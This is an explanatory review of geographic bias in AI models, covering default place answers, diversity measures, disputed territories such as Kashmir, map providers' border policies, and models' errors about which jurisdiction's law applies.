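These failures are visible because a program that calls a missing function stops with an error message. Mistakes made before the calculation starts are harder to notice. *AI's Blind Spots* (Beneduce, Luca and Lepri, 2025) reports that image generators confuse places that have European-sounding names, such as Frankfort, the capital of Kentucky. Liu and colleagues note that software for matching names to locations often picks the larger or more populous candidate, so it tends to match "Rome" to the Italian city even when the text is about Rome, Georgia. A geometry library will then compute the distance to the wrong city to several decimal places, which makes the answer look more trustworthy.

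The library also can't check whether the calculation suits the question. Two villages on opposite banks of a river may be one kilometre apart in a straight line but forty by road. The library uses whatever boundary the script supplies, even one that a neighbouring state disputes, and a region like the Alps has no agreed boundary.

Janowicz and colleagues used an invented country to show that a model can explain a principle and still fail to apply it. In many countries, city sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second city has about half as many people as the largest, the third about a third, and so on. Every model they asked could explain this. They then asked five models to imagine Novaterra, a rich island nation of 60 million people, and to list its 30 largest cities with their populations.

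Only two of the 25 outputs, both from GPT-5, mentioned a rule like Zipf's law and gave city sizes roughly in line with it. No model kept to the country's total population, and many lists passed 60 million before the tenth city. Real countries often depart from Zipf's law, so it is debatable whether ignoring it is an error, but a country's cities can't hold more people than the country does. A few lines of code would have kept the sizes within the total, if the system had identified the task as one that needed a calculation. For example, if the largest city had 10 million people, Zipf's law would give the 30 largest cities a total of about 40 million.

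Code doesn't close the gap between rich and poor countries either. With the correct facts supplied, all nine models in *MultiGlobeQA* did worse on low-income countries than on high-income ones, by 2 to 9 points. For the open-weight models, the gap was wider than without the facts. This seems to contradict the Cohere result, but a *WorldBench* answer is a single number that a model can copy from a page, while these questions require the model to work with the facts it is given. Böckling and colleagues add that the supplied facts were typically 1.4 times as long for high-income countries, so they can't say whether familiarity or the amount of evidence caused the gap.

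### The same few places

When many places would be correct answers, models tend to name the same few. In *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026), Liu, Janowicz and others asked 11 language models for examples of 297 kinds of geographic feature. All 11 consistently named the San Diego Zoo when asked for a zoo. Ten named the Everglades when asked for a wetland, and eight mostly named Paris when asked for a city. Across all the categories, the examples leaned towards the United States and the West.

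To measure this, *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* (2025) borrowed the Hill number from ecology, where it describes how varied the species in a habitat are. The Hill number turns an uneven mixture into an equivalent number of equally common species or, in this case, places. If pᵢ is the share of answers that name place i, the Hill number of order a is:

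(Σ pᵢᵃ)^(1/(1−a))

The order sets how much weight common places get:

- Order 0 is the number of different places, however rarely each one appears.
- Order 1 is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the limit of the formula as a approaches 1. It weights each place by its share.
- Order 2 is 1/Σ pᵢ², which depends mostly on the commonest places.

*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) explains the Hill number, a measure of diversity, with two forests of 1,000 trees. Forest A has ten species with 100 trees each, so its Hill number is 10 at every order. Forest B has 900 trees of one species and 100 of another. Its Hill number at order 2 is only about 1.2, despite the two species, because you would nearly always meet the same kind of tree.

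Janowicz and colleagues sent GPT-5.1 the prompt "Name a country, please." 200 times in separate conversations, and it answered Japan 168 times. When they changed the prompt to "Please name a country.", it answered Canada 104 times. They don't report the other counts, but they say that no third country appeared until they raised the model's temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.3 to 1.0. The other 32 answers to the first prompt must therefore have been Canada, and the other 96 to the second must have been Japan.

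For the first prompt, the shares are 0.84 and 0.16. The order-1 sum is 0.84 × 0.174 + 0.16 × 1.833, or about 0.44, and exp(0.44) is about 1.55. The table gives the other values.

| Case | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Forest B | 2 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| "Name a country, please." | 2 | 1.55 | 1.37 |
| "Please name a country." | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Both results are very low. If GPT-5.1 had been equally likely to pick any of the 193 members of the United Nations, 200 runs would have produced about 125 different countries.

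Moving the "please" slightly raised the Hill number, which measures diversity, but it also changed the most common answer from Japan to Canada. The Hill number does not depend on which places are in the mixture, so a model that always answered Japan and one that always answered Canada would both score exactly 1. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers reflects the change. It is 0.36, which means that rewording the request without altering its meaning redistributed more than a third of the answers.

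The ordinary Hill number also ignores how similar places are. It treats pictures of two churches as being as varied as pictures of a church and an opera house, though most people would say the two churches are less varied. Liu and colleagues therefore used a version that discounts similar places, and measured similarity by the number of steps between two landmarks' entries in the Wikidata database. Vienna's cathedral, St. Stephen's, is three steps from another church, the Karlskirche, so their similarity is 1/(1+3), or 0.25. It is four steps from the State Opera, so their similarity is 0.2. A model that drew each landmark in a pair half the time would have an order-2 score of 1.60 for the two churches and 1.67 for the cathedral and the opera house. The difference is in the right direction but small, and it depends on how Wikidata's editors happen to have arranged their categories.

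### Why defaults form

Skewed training data is again part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues review the best-known figures, which come from image collections. In ImageNet, which researchers used to train and test many early image classifiers, 45 percent of the pictures came from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India. In Open Images, the shares were 32, 1 and 2 percent. Classifiers trained on these collections had trouble recognising bridegrooms in pictures from other parts of the world, and assigned higher confidence to photographs from the US and Australia than to those from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

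Skewed training data could well explain why models answer with the San Diego Zoo and the Everglades, but it explains their choice of countries less well. If models named the country that appears most often in their training text, many would probably say the United States, not Japan or Canada. Janowicz and colleagues add that skewed data doesn't readily explain why a small change of wording matters so much, or why models from the same company disagree. GPT-4.1 answered Brazil in 190 of 200 runs, while GPT-5 mostly answered Japan and gave Brazil 4 times.

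Post-training may narrow the answers further. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more varied answers than later GPT models, and *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity* likewise found that less advanced models could be more varied than the best ones of the time. In *Whose Truth?*, Janowicz and colleagues relay a suggestion that this is a side effect of efforts to reduce hallucination (confident invention). This is plausible because a model trained to avoid risky answers will name a famous zoo rather than an obscure one. But successive models also differ in size and training text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of post-training. Comparing the same model before and after post-training on these 297 categories would be a better test.

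Temperature affects the counts directly. At temperature T, the odds between two possible next words are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose GPT-5.1 at temperature 1 favoured Japan over Canada by 1.64 to 1. At 0.3, the odds would be 1.64 to the power 3.33, or about 5.2 to 1, which is close to the observed 168 to 32. The same reasoning puts the second prompt at nearly even odds at either temperature. The rewording would then have moved Japan's share from about 62 to 49 percent at temperature 1, and the low setting stretched this into a fall from 84 to 48 percent. (The calculation assumes that the model chooses the country in a single step.)

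Low temperature probably accounts for much of the sensitivity to wording, but not for the lack of variety, since even at 1.0 GPT-5.1 only occasionally named a third country. Across the 297 categories, answers generally became more varied as the temperature rose, though Liu and colleagues warn that raising it may reduce accuracy. Janowicz and colleagues propose measuring the strength of a default by finding the lowest temperature at which other answers appear with a set frequency. The San Diego Zoo is one such default, and the answers that replace it at higher temperatures include Schönbrunn in Vienna and Prospect Park in Brooklyn.

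### When a default is an error

The San Diego Zoo is a correct answer when someone asks a model for an example of a zoo. Psychologists have long known that people also think of some members of a category more readily than others, and *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* adapts one of their experiments. But people's defaults differ. If you ask ten friends where to go on holiday, you will probably hear several suggestions, whereas one model may suggest the same place in ten separate conversations.

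Whether that counts as bias depends on what you compare it with. Liu and colleagues define bias as a systematic departure from a reference distribution, but leave open how much diversity to expect. For the request "Name a country", one possible reference gives every country an equal chance, so Nauru would be named as often as India. Another weights countries by population, so India and China together would make up about a third of the answers. GPT-5.1's answers match neither, but nothing in the request makes one reference more appropriate than another, and the choice makes no difference to most users.

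Errors about places matter more when people act on the answers. Janowicz and colleagues mention overtourism as a possible consequence, since a system that recommends the same few places to millions of people could add to the crowds there. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi, in *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, found disparities between countries in travel recommendations and in stories set in particular places. Beneduce and colleagues found that image generators tend to produce big-city scenes and leave out rural states and smaller cities. A student who uses these pictures to learn what a country looks like would get a misleading idea of it, even if each picture was accurate.

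A default can also make a single answer false. Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's image systems for a picture of Vienna in 30 separate sessions per model. In one example, GPT-4o expanded the request to include both St. Stephen's Cathedral and the State Opera, and the resulting picture showed the opera house directly behind the cathedral, a view that does not exist.

The clearest errors occur when the user doesn't name a place and the model uses a default. If a family in Vienna asks which zoo to visit on Saturday, the model should recommend Schönbrunn rather than San Diego Zoo.

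## Disputed territories and place names

A model that suggests an afternoon trip to San Diego to a family in Vienna has clearly made a mistake, but there is no agreed answer to which country Srinagar, the largest city in the Kashmir Valley, is in. India governs the city and Pakistan claims it. According to *Geopolitical views*, a guide from the digital map supplier HERE, each country considers all of Kashmir its own.

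Territorial disputes are harder to accommodate than differences in custom. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, note that a person can accept that people elsewhere behave differently, whereas one country's claim to a territory rules out the other's. Ordinary tests of factual recall handle such disputes badly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a test whose answer key, taken from Wikidata, lists Loaita Cay in the Spratly Islands under Vietnam. China and the Philippines also claim the cay, so a model could lose a mark for a defensible answer.

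The law may also forbid one of the answers. Google said in a statement quoted by The Week (2020) that its localised products show a country's position because local law requires it. Microsoft tells developers who use Azure Maps to obey the mapping laws of every country where they make the maps available. A company that published one map of Kashmir worldwide could break the law in India, in Pakistan or in both.

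### Five ways to answer a question about Kashmir

India and Pakistan have divided Kashmir between them since the late 1940s. India governs Jammu, the Kashmir Valley and Ladakh, while Pakistan governs Gilgit-Baltistan and the strip it calls Azad Kashmir. China holds Aksai Chin, which India also claims. The table shows how a chatbot would answer under each of five rules if someone asked which country Srinagar or Gilgit is in.

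| What the answer follows | Srinagar | Gilgit |
|---|---|---|
| The user's national version | India for users in India, Pakistan for users in Pakistan | The same |
| The language of the question | India in Hindi, Pakistan in Urdu | The same |
| Control on the ground | India | Pakistan |
| The UN's position | Final status not agreed | Final status not agreed |
| A statement of the dispute | India governs it and Pakistan claims it | Pakistan governs it and India claims it |

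National versions give people the answer their government wants them to see. Janowicz and colleagues cite Google Maps as a precedent for this approach, and write that a system cannot make statements about Kashmir without understanding the user's origin and current location. But origin and location can differ, as they do for an Indian student in London, and there is no national version for a user from Brazil.

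Location is also used differently here than in the drinking-age example, where the rule depends on where someone wants to buy the beer. If g in the formal definition is the place the question concerns, the appropriate answer about Srinagar should be the same for everybody. The definition allows different answers for different countries only if g is the user's location.

Language is an even worse guide. Tens of millions of Indians speak Urdu, and both countries use English for official business.

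Assigning a territory to whichever country controls it gives a short answer that helps with practical matters, such as which country's visa a traveller needs. However, this rule treats every successful occupation as ownership. Under it, Crimea would count as part of Russia, which has controlled it since 2014, although most countries consider it part of Ukraine.

UN maps usually mark the Line of Control between the Indian and Pakistani sides with a dotted line and include a note that the parties have not agreed on the final status of Jammu and Kashmir. Governments also contest UN maps. In September 2026, India voted for a UN resolution supporting world maps that show the true size of countries, particularly in Africa. India's foreign ministry then asked for the map to show Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh as Indian territory, according to Hindustan Times' *UN-backed world map must depict J&K,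 Ladakh accurately* (2026). Pakistan raised the territory again a day later, as Hindustan Times' *A day after India's UN map remarks, Pakistan provokes again* (2026) reported.

Describing the dispute takes more words than stating one side's position, but people on both sides could accept the description as accurate. It is hard to word because "governs", "administers" and "occupies" each suggest a different view of who is right.

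### What map services do

Map companies have dealt with this problem longer than AI developers. Google (2010) wrote that governments and international bodies often disagree about borders. Ubergizmo (2020) quoted a Google Maps director who said that the company stayed neutral and drew disputed borders as dashed grey lines, but followed local legislation in countries with their own version of the service. The Week relayed a *Washington Post* report that viewers in India saw Kashmir as wholly Indian, while viewers elsewhere, including in Pakistan, saw a dotted outline.

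Google's help page, *Understand country borders and names*, says that solid grey lines mark undisputed borders. Dashed grey lines mark both disputed borders and provisional ones that all the states involved use, so a viewer can't tell from the line alone whether a border is disputed. The page says that place names follow the browser's language, but it doesn't mention that a border can depend on the viewer's country.

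Other companies let their customers choose. Azure Maps has a setting called View, with Indian, Pakistani and other national options and a "Unified" default. The setting affects search results as well as the map. Developers can have the service pick a view from the user's IP address, but Microsoft tells them to find out where their users are and set the view correctly, which leaves them with much of the responsibility. Mapbox's *Dynamically change disputed national borders* describes a similar "worldview" setting, whose Indian option includes more of Kashmir than the Chinese or American one.

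HERE's *Supported political views* gives the most detail. It lists 23 disputes and 15 national views for the company's search service, along with a default that HERE calls neutral and that its own Geopolitical Board decides. These are five of the entries:

| Territory | Default | Alternative view |
|---|---|---|
| Jammu and Kashmir | Part of India | Part of Pakistan |
| Gilgit-Baltistan | Part of Pakistan | Part of India |
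| Crimea | Part of Ukraine | Part of Russia |
| Golan Heights | Part of Israel | Part of Syria |
| Western Sahara | A separate country | Part of Morocco |

The default matches control on the ground in Kashmir and the Golan Heights, but not in Crimea. None of the five rules above would produce this list on its own, so the board must be judging case by case. HERE's defaults also differ between products. According to *Explore geopolitical views*, HERE's map images show disputed territories with dashed borders unless the customer asks for a national view. An app that used HERE's map images and its search could show Srinagar in disputed territory on the map but in India in the search results.

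### Renamed waters, 2025 and 2026

Place names cause similar arguments even when nobody disputes the territory. In 2025 Google Maps changed the Gulf of Mexico to the Gulf of America for users in the United States. Constantin (2026) reported on 30 August 2026, in *Google Maps relabels Lake Ontario as Lake America for US users*, that Google Maps had also renamed Lake Ontario after a change to a federal database. European users see both names for the lake, and users in Canada still see Lake Ontario, according to Gizchina's *Google Maps* (2026).

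Place names are easier to handle than sovereignty because one label can show two names, as on Google's European maps. But if a company follows official databases, a government can create a dispute by changing a name in its database.

Google may not accept every name change a government wants. In October 2026, President Trump told a crowd in South Carolina that he had asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to consider renaming the Atlantic. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google sounds like it's had enough* that Pichai would not agree. If so, Google's policy on names depends partly on its own judgment about which changes are reasonable, not only on what governments decide.

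### BorderLines

Chatbots don't usually have a setting like View, but their answers can still vary with the language of the question. Li and colleagues built a dataset called BorderLines to measure this. They took 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list as of May 2023 and wrote a multiple-choice question for each, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. They then asked each question in English and in the main language of every claimant, for a total of 726 questions in 49 languages.

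The researchers translated the sentence template and the place names separately with Google Translate to keep the wording the same across territories. For 161 territories, Wikipedia listed a single controlling country, which served as the reference answer. The other 90 had no clear controller.

Each comparison between two answers scores 100 if they name the same country and 0 if they don't. Li and colleagues averaged these scores to measure three things:

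- **Factual recall** is how often the answer in English matches the reference.
- **Geopolitical bias** compares how often the model names the controller when the question is in the controller's language (C) and when it is in the other claimants' languages (N). The formula is (C − N) / N, so a model that ignores the language scores zero.
- **Consistency** is how often answers to the same question in two different languages agree, whether or not they match the reference.

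The March 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the reference in 79.5 percent of cases in English. It named the controller 76.9 percent of the time in the controller's language and 63.2 percent of the time in the other languages, a bias of about 22 percent in relative terms. Its consistency score was 70.8, compared with 43.5 for random guessing.

Li and colleagues also told GPT-4 to answer as a citizen of the country whose language it was using, and the bias rose to about 34 percent. When they told it to answer as a UN peacekeeper instead, the bias fell to about 10 percent, but consistency on territories without a clear controller also fell, from 65.6 to 56.3.

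The effect of the peacekeeper instruction also varied by territory. With the plain instructions, GPT-4 assigned Crimea to Russia in Russian and to Ukraine in Ukrainian, and the peacekeeper instruction made it answer "Ukraine" in both. For the Golan Heights, the plain instructions produced "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, but the peacekeeper instruction changed the Arabic answer to "Syria", so the two answers no longer matched. Instructing GPT-4 to be neutral therefore does not reliably make its answers consistent across languages.

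Retrieval gave mixed results in later work on the same disputes. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), GPT-4o kept assigning disputed territory along the Yalu River to China after receiving extra documents. GPT-4o-mini switched to North Korea on all the English questions, although most of the documents were irrelevant and the rest neutral. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) had models weigh the arguments in the retrieved documents against one another, which made GPT-4o's answers more consistent across languages than ordinary retrieval did.

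### Newer tests of prompt language

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) put 24 political questions to nine models, including GPT-5. Seven of the questions concerned countries with different languages, and in 36.7 percent of those cases the model's position reversed between the two languages. For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claims in the Aegean when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

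On Kashmir, eight of the nine models sided with India and o3-mini took no side. But seven of the eight gave the opposite answer to at least one of three English wordings, and o3-mini took a side when asked in each of the four other ways. Alali and colleagues asked which side was "justified", which is more a question of judgment than of fact, so a model that sides with India might still describe the dispute correctly.

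The form of the question also affects the answer. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested four small models from South Korea, China, Japan and the US, along with GPT-4, on four East Asian disputes. The models most often gave neutral answers or none to open questions, but took a side when forced to choose. The Korean model, Bllossom, supported Korea's claim to the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima in 12 of 16 answers, and Japan's in one. The Japanese model showed no clear preference for Japan.

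Kim and Kim conclude that the query language has the most effect on answers to plain factual questions, and that a model's origin has more effect on answers about disputes. But their factual questions all asked about "your country", as in "What is your country's name?" If someone asks that in Korean, "South Korea" is a sensible guess about what they mean, so some of what Kim and Kim count as bias may be reasonable interpretation.

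Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten in both languages. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English. Ko takes this gap as a sign of deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners. A simpler explanation is that all the Chinese questions were in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which may have prompted answers closer to Taiwanese usage. Ko did not test the simplified characters used in mainland China.

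In Ko's results, five of the 17 models had the same pass or fail on every question in both languages. Ko's headline figure of 15 models that were inconsistent between languages is actually the number that fell short of full marks.

Ko is also a member of Taiwan's parliament. The scores measure agreement with one claimant's position, because an answer passes only if it acknowledges Taiwan's sovereignty. An answer fails automatically if it contains phrases such as "One China principle", so even an accurate account of Beijing's position could fail.

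The language of a request can bring up a conflict even when the task is not political. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of the user's "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. When the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, every model tended to choose Russian. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the user to clarify more often than the others, which is the better response to an ambiguous request.

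### Whether the bias comes from post-training

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn different accounts of a dispute from text in different languages. Alali and colleagues also point to pre-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that geopolitical bias comes from post-training instead.

Bladon and Bent compared seven models of 7 to 9 billion parameters before and after post-training. Three were Western (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 4 8B) and four were Chinese (Qwen 2.5 7B, Baichuan 2 7B, Yi 1.5 9B and GLM 4 9B). Each model read short accounts of incidents between two countries and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. In one account, a military aircraft from one country crosses the border and the other country shoots it down. The first country claims a navigation error and the second calls the incursion deliberate. Bladon and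 Bent used 28 pairs of countries in these accounts and ran the test in English, French and Chinese.

To separate a preference for a country from a preference for an answer's letter or position, the researchers swapped the order of the countries, gave each the role of aggressor in turn, and also asked which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name China as the more justified side and the other country as the less justified one. The main results come from the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answer usually switched countries when the question was reversed.

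The scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a model favours China. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and −1 means the same odds against. In English, the four Chinese models scored as follows:

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
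| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

All three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent therefore count six of the seven models, all but Yi, as moving towards their maker's side. For the Western models, "the maker's side" only means against China. Mistral, which is French, still scored −1.46 in English on favouring France after post-training.

Qwen is by far the clearest case, going from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible weakened the preference but didn't remove it. Qwen also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, while Mistral preferred Bretherland. The bias therefore can't depend only on what the models have read about real countries.

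But Qwen scored +2.91 when it had to answer at once with a single letter. When it could first explain its reasoning in a sentence or two, the score fell to +0.84, and its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. Chatbot users normally see an explanation, so the single-letter test probably overstates what they would notice.

The general claim has weaker support than the Qwen result. If each model were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur by chance one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but it too covers only seven models. GLM's base version behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some post-training. Without GLM, five of the six remaining models moved in the same direction.

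The base models may also have preferences that the test missed. Qwen's base version put 99.8 percent of its probability on the two permitted letters, which Bladon and Bent take as evidence that the test works on it. But a base model could choose between the letters mostly by their position, and averaging over both orders would then give a score near zero whatever it had learned about China. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training might reveal a bias instead of creating one, and they can't tell which step of post-training matters or whether any company intended the result.

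The findings on prompt language are mixed. Mistral's score on favouring France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French, but the two scores are hard to compare because it put only 9 percent of its probability on the permitted letters in English and 60 percent in French. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven models towards China, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45). They made Qwen less favourable to China. Another language model, Claude, translated the scenarios, and its choice of words may have affected the scores.

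In BorderLines, post-training reduced the bias of BLOOM, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 94 to 37 percent. This does not necessarily contradict the findings above, because BorderLines measures how much an answer changes with the language, while Bladon and Bent's main score measures which country a model favours in one language. Post-training could make a model more consistent across languages and also more partisan in all of them.

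### Changing the answer or describing the dispute

Changing the answer by location lets a company obey national mapping laws and keep operating in the countries that have them. It also gives users a short answer that agrees with their own country's official maps, but they may never learn that the territory is disputed. A student in Delhi who reads only that Gilgit is in India could plan a trip there without realising that Pakistan controls the border. Li and colleagues object that giving people different "facts" about the same territory deepens the division between them. And if the system infers location from an IP address, a user who travels abroad can get a different answer about which country a city belongs to.

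Describing the dispute to everyone avoids these problems and requires no information about the user, despite what Janowicz and colleagues write about Kashmir. "India governs Srinagar, and Pakistan claims it" is true in Delhi, Karachi and London. But such a description may be unlawful in some countries, and someone has to decide which claims to mention and how much weight to give them. An answer that set Russia's claim to Crimea beside Ukraine's, without adding that most countries recognise only Ukraine's, would make the two look equally well supported.

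Google Maps is a weaker precedent for chatbots than Janowicz and colleagues suggest. A map has to draw a border somewhere and has room for only a few words, whereas a chatbot can explain in two sentences who governs a place, who claims it and what most other countries recognise. Such an explanation is a better default for chatbots, though location could still affect smaller things, such as which of two names comes first. Where a law forbids the explanation, the company could at least tell users that the law has affected the answer, if that is legal. Whether the company should comply is a separate question about the legitimacy of the demand.

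Most of the tests above would give a chatbot no credit for such a description. BorderLines instructed GPT-4 always to pick one country, and Bladon and Bent's main test measures only the probability of a single letter. A fairer test would use an open question and check whether the answer correctly names who controls the territory and who claims it, and whether those facts stay the same in every language.

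## Differences in law between jurisdictions

Most legal questions have a written answer, but an AI system first has to find the right text. It must choose a jurisdiction (the territory or authority whose law applies), check whether state or city law differs from national law, and work out which version of the rule was in force at the time.

### A deposit in Los Angeles

One test case in *Place Matters*, by Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), concerns a tenant whose lease has ended and who still hasn't got the deposit back after 45 days. Suppose the flat is in Los Angeles and the tenant is a German citizen who has since moved home to Munich.

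The tenant's nationality and present location make no difference here, because the law where the property is located generally governs the tenancy. The legal age for buying beer likewise depends on where the shop is. Nationality does matter for income tax in the United States, which taxes its citizens even when they live abroad. The law that applies to a dispute with a shop may depend on where the shop does business or where the customer lives.

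These connections can point to different laws. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan et al., 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. Under Californian law the teenager may be able to cancel the contract, while under German law the contract may need a legal representative's approval. If a teenager in Berlin buys from a Californian company, someone must first work out which law governs the contract. The website's terms may name a law, but consumer law may override that choice.

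The next step with the deposit is to find which level of government sets the rules. In the United States, states set the deadline for returning it. The California Civil Code, as Curran and colleagues quote it, gives the landlord 21 calendar days after the tenant moves out to send an itemised statement and return whatever remains. Cities can add their own rules, so Curran and colleagues named a city in every prompt, not just a country.

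Finally, the 21 days run from the day the tenant moved out, not from the end of the lease. If the tenant left on the lease's last day, the landlord is now 24 days late, but if the tenant stayed another 30 days, the landlord still has six days.

Statutes also change over time. One model gave the correct deadline but cited subsection (g)(1), whereas the lawyers who checked its answer found the rule at (h)(1). You would expect this mistake from a model that had learned the statute before legislators inserted a new subsection, although Curran and colleagues don't say whether this happened.

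### Which country a model assumes

Users often don't name the place they are asking about. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested what models do in that case, using 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". Seven models received each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese, under three conditions: no added instructions, an instruction to be helpful, and an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 replies assumed, without seeing which model had written it. A second person coded 150 of the replies and agreed with the first on 125.

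| Models and condition | English prompts: percent using US rules | Chinese prompts: percent using Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Four US models, no added instructions | 29.2 | 42.9 |
| Three Chinese models, no added instructions | 16.1 | 61.7 |
| Four US models, only one answer | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| Three Chinese models, only one answer | 81.1 | 46.1 |

When required to give one answer, the seven models together applied US rules in 74.5 percent of English replies and Chinese rules in 53.3 percent of Chinese replies. The language of the prompt affected the choice of rules more than the developer's country did. US models almost never applied US rules when the prompt was in Chinese.

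The one-answer condition exaggerates the problem, since it discourages a model from asking where the user lives. Without added instructions, about 70 percent of the US models' English replies compared several countries or stayed general. Guessing a country from the Chinese prompts is also more reasonable than guessing from the English ones, because the sample Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, while English is an official language in dozens of countries. Still, either guess would serve a Chinese speaker who works in Toronto badly. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location or say at the start which country's rules it is assuming.

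*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the same tendency, using real English queries. Another model judged that 9.13 percent of answers without web search, and 13.13 percent with it, assumed American laws, institutions or norms without any cue from the user. Search significantly reduced the rate for Gemini but not for the other two.

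These rates probably understate the problem for legal questions. Only 247 of the 3,077 queries in the collection (8 percent) were about legal matters. Many of the others, such as a request for foods high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere.

### Accuracy when the place is known

Naming the place doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Curran and colleagues took 100 problems from a Reddit forum for legal advice, removed the local terms, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. They asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to answer, cite a provision and summarise it. They ran each prompt ten times and kept the most common reply, for a total of 900. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the provisions.

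The summaries contained errors in 45 percent of replies for Los Angeles, 55 percent for London and 61 percent for Sydney. These figures include minor errors, such as the wrong subsection letter in the deposit case. The rates of major errors were 24, 37 and 46 percent, a wider gap between cities than for all errors combined.

Error rates also differed between levels of government in Sydney, where both Australian federal law and New South Wales law apply. Of the summaries that cited the federal Fair Work Act, 39 percent were wrong, compared with all 32 that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act. Some of this gap is due to subject matter, since housing questions had the highest error rate in all three cities. Curran and colleagues suspect that models see less text about the laws of smaller jurisdictions, but they had no access to the training data. Californian law may also be easier to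 learn because it is concentrated in a few large codes; the models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London.

A user would have trouble spotting these errors. Checking that the cited law exists would rarely expose them, because only 0.5 percent of replies cited a law that didn't. Repetition was a better guide, since replies that came back in identical words most of the ten times were much less likely to be wrong.

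Newer models do far better on multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues wrote neutral scenarios on 55 legal issues and asked what the legal outcome would be under Chinese, Californian or German law. GPT-5.6 chose correctly 99.6 percent of the time when the jurisdiction was named, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 98.3 percent of the time. However, the test included only questions on which three other models had agreed on the answer, which would have removed many of the hard ones. The models were worse at citing the law than at stating the outcome, with GPT-5.6's citations scoring 60 out of 100.

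When the models had to match a set of conclusions to the three jurisdictions, GPT-5.6 got all three right only 43.7 percent of the time, compared with 86.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise legal rules and still attach them to the wrong legal system. That may be true, but GPT-5.6's score is hard to interpret. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, was one of the three models that had to agree on these questions, so it is odd that GPT-5.6 failed most of them. GPT-5.6 also seems to have rarely got only one or two of the three right, which looks more like trouble with the format than confusion about the law.

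Accuracy also varies between jurisdictions when models use retrieval. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested models on US state labour law with access to each state's code. Their average F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly reported rules, ranged from 0.52 out of 1 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas.

### The wrong state or the wrong year

A figure that is wrong for one state may be correct for another. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) tested this with the income limits for Medicaid (the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes), which vary by state. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three of these limits in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The models had no search tools and answered without extended reasoning.

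The models were right in 48 to 68 percent of answers about pregnant women and infants, but in only 21 to 28 percent of answers about parents. For 10 of the 153 limits, Claude gave another state's current figure both times it was asked. GPT did so for 25 limits. In one answer about infants in New Mexico, GPT gave New York's limit.

Outdated limits were about as common as limits from other states. Claude repeatedly gave a state's own outdated limit in 22 cases and GPT in 16. The two errors are easy to confuse. Claude's answer for parents in Oklahoma, 41 percent of the federal poverty level, is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's own limit in 2018. If Feng had counted every wrong answer that matched another state's limit as a mix-up between states, the totals for that error would have been 37 for Claude and 47 for GPT. A developer who relied on those totals might try to stop the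 model mixing up states when the main problem was outdated data.

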